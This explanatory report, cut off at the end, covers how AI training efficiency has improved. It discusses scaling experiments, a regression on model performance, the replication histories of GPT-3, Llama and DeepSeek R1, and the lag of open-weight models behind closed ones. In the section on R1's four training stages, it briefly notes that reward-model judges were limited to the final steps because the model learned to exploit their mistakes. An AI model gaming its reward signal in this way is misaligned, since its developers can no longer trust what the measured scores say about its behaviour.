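The 3.7× assumes that, before Chinchilla, developers followed OpenAI's 2020 advice to favour very large models. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the gain from correcting this at about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 11× at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-3. But OpenAI made GPT-3 considerably smaller than its own rule implied. For GPT-3's actual size and amount of training text, the underlying Chinchilla formula implies that a better-balanced model could have matched it with about a third of the compute, a gain of 3×. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers were using.

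The transformer's 352× is much less certain. The largest network in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho described an earlier version of the calculation as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the curves still agree at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485× when the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent narrower than the team measured, and rises to 35,860× when it is 25 per cent wider.

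The comparison may also be unfair to either design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, which left little room for attention's advantage on long texts to appear. The transformer and Chinchilla together still accounted for most of the gain in all the team's variations, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular multiple.

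Mixture of experts may account for a larger share of the gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply from a research organisation, cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, with the gain increasing with compute in both. Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000× and leave about 3 per cent of the doublings to methods whose value doesn't grow with scale. Mixture of experts also came largely from Google, so this change would strengthen the case that frontier models depend on the company's papers.

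### Why efficiency seemed to improve every year

An older estimate differs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with parameters and data becoming steadily more effective each year. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, compute efficiency would have risen about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. The paper estimated the transformer's contribution at only 7.2×, or about a fifth of the doublings, with a range of 3.3× to 45.7×.

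Their model makes progress depend mainly on time, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose researchers invent one method whose value grows with compute, and compute budgets then quadruple every year. Efficiency measured against the old method will improve every year even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues show this with transformers that use a mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers.

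Ho and colleagues warned of this problem in their 2024 paper, writing that their extrapolation ignored the effect of scale and that they had not seen a gain of even 10,000× in their data. Their model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true yearly rate might be as much as nine times slower.

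Using the earlier version of Gundlach's figures, which ran to 2025, Forethought calculates a total gain of 21,400× with the historical growth in compute, but only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155× still comes from the transformer. A developer that could read every paper but could not increase its compute would therefore have received a small fraction of the benefit.

These results also bear on how long the field would have gone without the transformer if Google had not published it. Forethought argues that the wait could not have been very long, because at 2026 budgets even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in small experiments, so researchers may not recognise its value until someone pays for a large one. Another well-funded developer would therefore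 have been the most likely to find the transformer, though neither argument gives a date.

### A regression on 809 models

Small experiments with public methods can't measure what developers keep to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for it in the records of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation is

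ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which allows for the fact that an extra point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms divide the differences between models into four components:

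- β log₁₀(compute) is the effect of scale.
- δ is shared progress, the average improvement from one period to the next among all developers.
- ν is the company effect, a developer's average advantage over a group of small developers after allowing for compute and date. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains, which belongs to the individual model.

The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Each of the other effects is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect/β). For the last period, from mid-2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Matching a score from that period with the methods of late 2022 and most of 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute.

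The study's main result concerns the improvement in the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, with 30.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, with 84.6 per cent. In log-odds, the improvement divides as follows.

| Component | Change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model-specific effect | −1.3 |
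| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that scale explains 77 per cent of Llama's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. These percentages depend on the baseline used to measure a model's compute, so the changes in the table are easier to interpret.

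Those changes depend heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The regression uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that puts it at about 5,000 times that of Llama 2. The team repeated the analysis without that site's figures, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model of the last period. Compute's contribution fell from 2.9 to 1.5, while that of shared progress stayed at 0.7. Compute was still the largest factor, but shared progress now contributed almost half as much, up from about a quarter.

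The study also applies one slope to models of every size, although its own coefficients suggest that the slope may differ. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, β was only 0.47. With that slope, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 would be worth 1.7 in log-odds instead of 2.9. The corresponding estimate of shared progress in that group is about 50×, although the uncertainty is very large with so few models. Shared methods may have helped large models more, but errors in the estimated compute of closed models would also flatten the slope, and a flatter slope inflates every gain converted with it. The general conclusion that the best models needed far more compute seems sound, but the 80 to 90 per cent figure is not precise.

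### Which companies have a secret sauce

All ten companies that Mertens and colleagues treat separately got more from their compute than small developers did. DeepSeek's advantage was equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute, Microsoft's to about 60 times, and Nvidia's to slightly more than Microsoft's. Across the whole sample, company effects accounted for roughly 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in performance. Mertens and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers differ in more than their budgets.

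The evidence is weakest for the companies at the centre of the debate. The estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI correspond to gains of roughly 9×, 10× and 13×, but each is so uncertain that there could be no gain at all, because few of their models were in the sample and outsiders had to guess the compute. Microsoft and Nvidia, which stand out most clearly, had released small models that were good for their size.

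Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that spread arises because a developer may tune one model for general knowledge and another for programming. Even so, the spread makes it hard to treat the secret sauce as a fixed property of a company, as the equation does.

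Company effects matter most for building models that match older ones with less compute. Google's Flan-UL2, the first model in the data to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, used 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. The regression attributes the saving about equally to shared progress and to Nvidia's own advantage.

That example also shows a flaw in the measure, which leaves out the compute used to train an earlier, larger model. With 10^21.4 FLOP, a 4-billion-parameter model can be trained on only about 100 billion tokens, very few for a model trained from scratch. Nvidia had instead pruned the larger model and then used distillation to restore the smaller one's performance.

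Mertens and colleagues explicitly include teacher models and datasets in the company effect. This is reasonable for comparing how efficiently companies can produce a good model, but misleading for judging whether a company could have done so alone, because a developer that trained its model on a rival model's answers would appear to have an efficient method of its own. The comparison group has a similar problem. For 770 models on the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, the team used the training-data size of one of 211 base models. Many of the sample's "developers" had therefore adapted a network that someone else had trained.

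### Comparing the experiments with the regression

The two studies seem to disagree. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of thousands of times to shared methods, while Mertens and colleagues find a gain of 7.5× and give most of the credit to compute. Neil Thompson of MIT co-authored both studies and the 2024 estimate.

Much of the difference comes from what they compare. The regression starts in late 2022, when nearly every developer of language models was already using transformers. A regression can only explain differences between the models in its sample, so the effect of a method they all share is absorbed into the constant β₀. The 7.5× measures what developers had in common beyond the transformer over roughly two years, and is almost no help in estimating how well any of them would have done without Google's 2017 paper.

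The transformer also affects how much the regression attributes to compute. On Gundlach's exponents, increasing an LSTM's compute 5,000-fold would cut its reducible loss by the same proportion as increasing a transformer's compute about 460-fold. Part of the return on compute spending therefore comes from a published design. The 460-fold figure relies on the same long extrapolation as the 352×, but the general point holds as long as reducible loss falls more steeply with compute for transformers than for LSTMs.

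The studies found no clear evidence that more recent methods make additional compute more valuable. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in its value between 2022 and 2025, and Gundlach's retro and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent. However, the regression's estimates did rise over time, and its margin of error was wide enough to allow for a real increase of 25%.

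Both studies leave out much of developers' later work. The regression covers models only up to March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, because the data don't record how much compute they use while answering. When the ten available reasoning models were added, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training was worth about 10× on some tests. OpenAI did not publish the method it used for o1, so this gain did not start as shared research, even if other developers soon found their own versions.

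The results also depend on the choice of test. MMLU-Pro rewards broad factual knowledge, which probably favours large models. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the regression estimated shared progress at 11× instead of 7.5×, and the spread between models from the same company widened from 41× to 186×. Compute still explained about three-quarters of the best models' performance.

### How much of the gain comes from data

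Neither study isolates the effect of better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by combining public model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set of pages selected with a trained classifier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text was worth 12× and the newer designs 3.7×, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

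Multiplying these gives about 44×, but the newest design and text together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. As in Gundlach's experiments, the product of the separate gains overstates the combined gain. Clean text may also help frontier models less. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can learn from almost anything. They add that many design changes helped mainly by keeping large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show.

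All the text in this experiment was public, and much of it came from the Common Crawl archive that OpenAI filtered for GPT-3. Published work on filtering is therefore shared research that developers can use, and at small scale it has contributed more than published work on model design since 2019. The experiment can't measure the contribution of the conversations, expert answers and synthetic text that frontier developers keep private.

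Newer estimates of overall progress are mostly higher than Patel and Han's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimated a gain of about 6× a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. He doubts that better designs alone could explain such a rate, since that would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two are not that different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text generated by other models.

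Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model and an early case of distillation. It kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A study that counted only DistilBERT's own training would record a gain of more than thirtyfold, but nobody could have made DistilBERT before Google trained BERT.

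## Case histories of replication: GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek R1

A developer that wants to match a rival's model must get many methods to work together, on chips it can afford, and usually without some of the details. The histories of GPT-3, Llama and o1 show how long this has taken. OpenAI published its method for GPT-3 but not the weights. Meta gave Llama's weights to approved researchers, and someone then leaked them publicly. OpenAI released neither the weights nor the method for o1.

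### GPT-3: the recipe without the model

OpenAI's May 2020 paper described GPT-3's architecture and training settings and reported its results at length. The company did not release the weights, training code or cleaned training text, and sold access to the model through an API. Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022. He drew on public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts.

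By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. It published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so the lag between publications was 19 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could also have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, which would put Gopher about 11 months behind.

Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. Nine other models of the same class came earlier, but their developers were pursuing their own designs. Meta's project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23 months had passed before a company with enough money decided to make a copy.

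For *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) took most of their model's dimensions and settings from OpenAI's paper. They also used GPT-2's tokenizer, Nvidia's public Megatron-LM code and part of the Pile, a text collection from the volunteer group EleutherAI. Running the 992 Nvidia A100 chips was harder. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Several times, the loss rose sharply instead of falling, and the team had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with smaller adjustments. Meta published its logbook of these problems with the paper.

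OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples. It fell somewhat behind when the prompt included them, which was the setting where GPT-3 had stood out. Cottier found OPT-175B about 2 per cent less accurate on average across the 14 tests he could compare, which only just meets his definition of a replication.

His cost estimates, with 90 per cent intervals, are as follows.

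| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from waiting, because Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used and better public software was available by 2022. Cottier estimates that publishing a model's training settings reduces the compute a replicator needs by only about 8 per cent. Energy use fell by less than cost. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open model of similar size, lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 324 for OPT. Cleaner electricity therefore partly explains Meta's claim that OPT had only a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint.

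Cottier identifies compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimates that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. A larger budget could make up for some missing expertise. With about $2 million for compute, only the three to seven best-equipped developers could have reproduced GPT-3, because the budget would not have covered many mistakes. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large models might have managed it. EleutherAI made the only other explicit attempt Cottier knew of. A cloud company lent it the chips for free, and it produced a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

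Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but Cottier thinks they weren't convinced that a much larger language model would be worth the money until they saw OpenAI's results. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that people there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, which then added "an organizational push".

### How long GPT-3 would have taken without OpenAI

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18, to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Either discovery would count, which matters because DeepMind took more than six months to finish Gopher even after reading the paper. He separately guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with the same interval. If so, a model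 like Gopher would otherwise have arrived about 13 months after GPT-3 instead of seven.

A third calculation asks how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than people would have expected. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months later. Allowing for the fact that the largest models usually run well ahead of the average cut this to two months. A researcher who had trained large models suggested about a year. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

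0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The inputs range from two months to more than two years, so the result depends heavily on how they are weighted. The result is consistent with a delay of months, because DeepMind had everything it needed except a reason to hurry, but it doesn't rule out a longer delay. Cottier says that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

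### Llama: weights that anyone could copy

In November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that the public could not immediately download any model clearly better than GPT-3. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B came close, but users had to apply for the weights. Meta announced Llama in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Its paper described the design, the settings and the public sources of the training text. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported, at less than a tenth of the size.

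Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week after the announcement, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall files that people had already downloaded.

Developers began adapting the models almost at once. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had the smallest version running on a laptop by storing each parameter in about four bits. In mid-March, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the same model that could follow instructions. The team paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples, then trained Llama on them for three hours on eight chips. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities followed at the end of the month with Vicuna, which they trained on conversations that ChatGPT users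 had shared.

Stanford used 24 chip-hours to fine-tune a model that Meta had pretrained with about 82,000. The training examples also depended on OpenAI's work. The results looked better than they were. A team led from Berkeley reported in May 2023 that models of this kind copied ChatGPT's style well but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy. Academic researchers could already apply to Meta for the weights, so the leak mattered most to hobbyists and companies.

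A few teams reproduced Llama without its weights. A group led by Together, a cloud company, rebuilt the training text from Meta's description and released it in April 2023. Two Berkeley researchers used it to train OpenLLaMA from scratch with donated computing time, and by June they had versions of up to 13 billion parameters that performed about as well as Meta's on most tests. They had needed less than four months, but they did not attempt the 65-billion-parameter model, which had taken Meta about a million chip-hours. In May 2023, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, a comparable open-weight model. The institute had started training it in December 2022, before Meta announced Llama, so without Meta the public would probably have had something similar a few months later.

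Other developers also used Llama's design without its weights. DeepSeek largely followed the design in its first general language model, in late 2023. The Chinese startup 01.AI also largely followed it and trained its own parameters, but drew criticism for giving Meta too little credit.

Meta allowed commercial use from Llama 2, in July 2023, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. A year later it named AT&T, DoorDash, Goldman Sachs and Zoom among Llama's users. The search company Perplexity built its own model on a later version of Llama. Using Llama saved these companies a great deal of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $62 million.

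Companies that used Llama also depended on Meta to keep releasing models. In April 2026, Meta replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark, a closed model. It partly reversed course in August by releasing Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and Mark Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to open models. Companies could keep running the versions of Llama they had already downloaded, but they could not get a newer open model from Meta between April and August.

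By the time Meta withdrew in 2026, users of open weights had other suppliers. When DeepSeek transferred R1's abilities to six smaller networks in January 2025, it built four on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Llama. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the starting points of supervised training projects that tried to reproduce those networks, and these projects also started from Qwen. Meta was therefore more pivotal for users of open weights in early 2023 than in 2026, when its withdrawal mainly left them with the work of switching models.

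### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It answered hard problems in mathematics and programming much better than earlier models did. OpenAI attributed this to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), without publishing the algorithm, the data or the scale. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers guessed that OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

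DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, with a report on how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores level with o1's in mathematics and competitive programming, but lower than o1's in factual knowledge and science.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Problems from a US school mathematics contest | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Rating in programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
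| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from China. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had announced higher scores for o1's successor, o3.

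### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning followed by a final result. A program then scored the answers by comparing the result with the known answer in mathematics and by running the code against tests in programming. It also gave some credit for following the required format. Nobody wrote example solutions or judged the reasoning itself.

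The scores went into an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If *r* is an answer's score, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, ignoring format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If 12 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

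If all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can only improve a model that already solves some problems some of the time, which is why V3-Base mattered so much. DeepSeek says V3-Base's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for the training to select from.

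Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. For each answer, the algorithm calculates ρ, the probability that the updated model gives to the answer divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The quantity to maximise is the average over the group of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β*D*

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once ρ reaches the upper limit, making a good answer more probable doesn't increase the objective any further. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

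GRPO is a simplified version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and later used for InstructGPT. PPO normally needs a second network, often as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek replaced that prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's own test on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was convenience.

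DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each. Its score on the AIME contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it began checking its own work. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

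1. It collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set.
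4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by reward models. These judges took part only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit their mistakes.

The model scored 74.0 per cent on AIME after the first two stages, slightly below R1-Zero, and 79.8 per cent when finished. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, it scored 87.6, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero. The first experiment had already produced nearly all of the mathematical ability, and the later stages made the model usable as a product.

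### What R1 cost, and what the figure leaves out

In a revised version of its report, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That covers 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating data and 41,000 for R1. The R1-Zero figure matches the hardware used, since 512 chips running for 198 hours come to about 101,000 chip-hours.

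The total excludes V3-Base. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for that model, or $5.576 million at the same rent, about 19 times the R1 total. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million hours from the network's design and the amount of text, so DeepSeek's number is believable for a single run. But DeepSeek says the number excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The R1 figure likewise excludes tests on a 30-billion-parameter model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek also tried two approaches that failed, scoring individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of possible solutions. Neither appears in the cost table, which also omits salaries and the price of owning a cluster.

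Trial runs can use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested four learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments in training, for one stage of an open model's post-training. Each test used 256 chips for 36 hours, so choosing this one setting took almost 37,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as the 41,000 DeepSeek used for the final R1. Cottier estimates that total compute for GPT-3 and for OPT cost about four times as much as the final run. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, the compute behind V3 alone would have cost about $20 million, though nobody outside the company knows the ratio.

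According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek could match o1 quickly because it already had a cluster, a strong base model and a team that had published GRPO almost a year earlier.

### Whether others found the method independently

Moonshot published its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. It reported similar mathematics scores and a similar method, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without a separate network to predict the reward. The two companies could hardly have copied each other's reports in so little time. In November 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had described training with checkable rewards in its open Tülu 3 project, and Alibaba had released a preview of its own reasoning model. Google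 followed with one in December.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek was not pivotal to the method's discovery, since Moonshot would have published something close to it anyway. DeepSeek may have been pivotal to its spread, because Moonshot did not release Kimi k1.5's weights. The evidence is much weaker on whether o1 was dispensable. All these models came out after OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning. Their developers may already have been close to the idea or may have redirected their work within days of the announcement, and the publication dates are consistent with both.

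R1 may also have benefited directly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining text included web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add such text on purpose, but OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

Other teams then set out to reproduce R1, since DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its full settings. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of these projects, including Hugging Face's Open-R1 and a low-cost version from Berkeley called TinyZero. In the comparison by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, Light-R1 scored 73.0 per cent on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's own model of that size. But all eight outside datasets that they describe for this kind of training contain reasoning generated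 by R1. These teams showed that they could transfer R1's ability to other models at low cost once R1 existed, which is easier than producing that ability from a base model.

### Comparing the cases

The measured time to a match depends heavily on which events count as the start and the finish.

| Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | DeepMind finishes Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3 paper | DeepMind publishes Gopher | 19 months |
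| GPT-3 paper | Meta releases OPT-175B | 23 months |
| Llama paper | Berkeley researchers finish OpenLLaMA 13B | Under 4 months |
| o1 preview | DeepSeek previews an early version of R1 | 10 weeks |
| o1 preview | DeepSeek releases R1 | 4 months |
| o1 version of December 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 5 weeks |

Even the longest interval for o1 may be too short. Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, so the company probably had a working version of the idea well before it announced o1.

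Replicating GPT-3 and replicating o1 were such different tasks that comparing them does not show that replication sped up between 2020 and 2025, or that secrecy had stopped working. Matching GPT-3 required a new pretraining run at a size that few developers had attempted, whereas DeepSeek matched o1 with a comparatively small amount of extra training on V3, a base model it had finished the month before. A rival that has already completed the earlier stages of training can catch up quickly when the leader improves a late one. OpenAI's silence about o1 therefore did little to hold back DeepSeek, but it would have been a much greater obstacle to a university without a model like V3.

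Followers also differed in how much they lacked expertise, chips or conviction. DeepMind lacked only the conviction that a larger model was worth building. EleutherAI had that conviction and knew the method, but didn't have enough chips. The people who adapted Llama needed very little of any of the three, because Meta had already done the expensive work of training the base model.

These histories cover only projects that somebody chose to publish. They leave out any failed attempts to match o1, and if there were many, replication was harder than R1 suggests. Another developer may also have had a similar model without announcing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year, in which case the true lag was shorter than the public one. These errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

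The sums were also small by the standards of 2026. Cottier estimates that all the compute for OPT cost $6 million, and DeepSeek estimates slightly less for V3's final training run. Anthropic spent more than a thousand times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

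## Benchmark measurements of how far followers lag

Researchers can use benchmark scores to measure many lags at once instead of following one replication project. They choose a score and count the time from when the first leading model reaches it to when the first follower does.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared the two models for the research firm SemiAnalysis on four tests of long tasks, such as software engineering and online research. They rescaled each test so that the best model scored 100, then averaged the scores. Kimi's average of 56.3 was higher than Opus's, which puts the lag at 147 days, or 4.8 months.

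On these tests, it took 4.8 months from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 until anyone could download a model as good. A backward-looking method measures how far behind the best open-weight model was in April 2026, while a forward-looking method measures how long open-weight models took to match Opus 4.5. Both give the same lag, but nobody could have known the forward-looking figure until April. On a graph of lags over time, this lag appears at April 2026 under the backward-looking method and at November 2025 under the forward-looking one.

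The forward-looking graph is biased toward making the latest lags look short. In August 2026, it could include a closed model from April only if a follower had already caught up with it, so slow catch-ups were missing. The backward-looking graph avoids this bias but leaves out leads that nobody has closed yet.

The measured lag also depends on the target score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On Epoch AI's list from May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so Kimi's lag behind Opus is again 4.8 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, so with a target of 150, Kimi's lag is 8.4 months. With a target of 151, the lag drops to 5.0 months, because the first closed model to reach that score appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The confidence intervals for Kimi (148.4 to 159.3)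 and Opus (147.3 to 157.3) also overlap so much that Kimi may not have passed Opus.

### Estimates from general tests

Averaging over many models smooths out some of these jumps. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

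The eight-point gap suggests a longer delay than the gap in months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. Open-weight models gained about five points between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. At that pace, they would need about seven months to gain eight points.

Other estimates are mostly longer than Epoch AI's averages. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. He helps build open models at the Allen Institute for AI and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he had little reason to exaggerate their lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

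Lambert distrusts averages because they can hide a very poor result on a single test. He also thinks developers can tune their models to public benchmarks fairly easily. Consistent with this, a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with published questions, but at 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can also train on published questions by accident. However, private tests have their own bias, because evaluators often keep the questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

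### Whether the gap is growing or shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast with each generation. They divide the history of language models into three periods and use different tests for each, because models eventually get near-perfect scores on any popular test. They measure how long an open-weight model took to pass an early leading closed model.

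| Period | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
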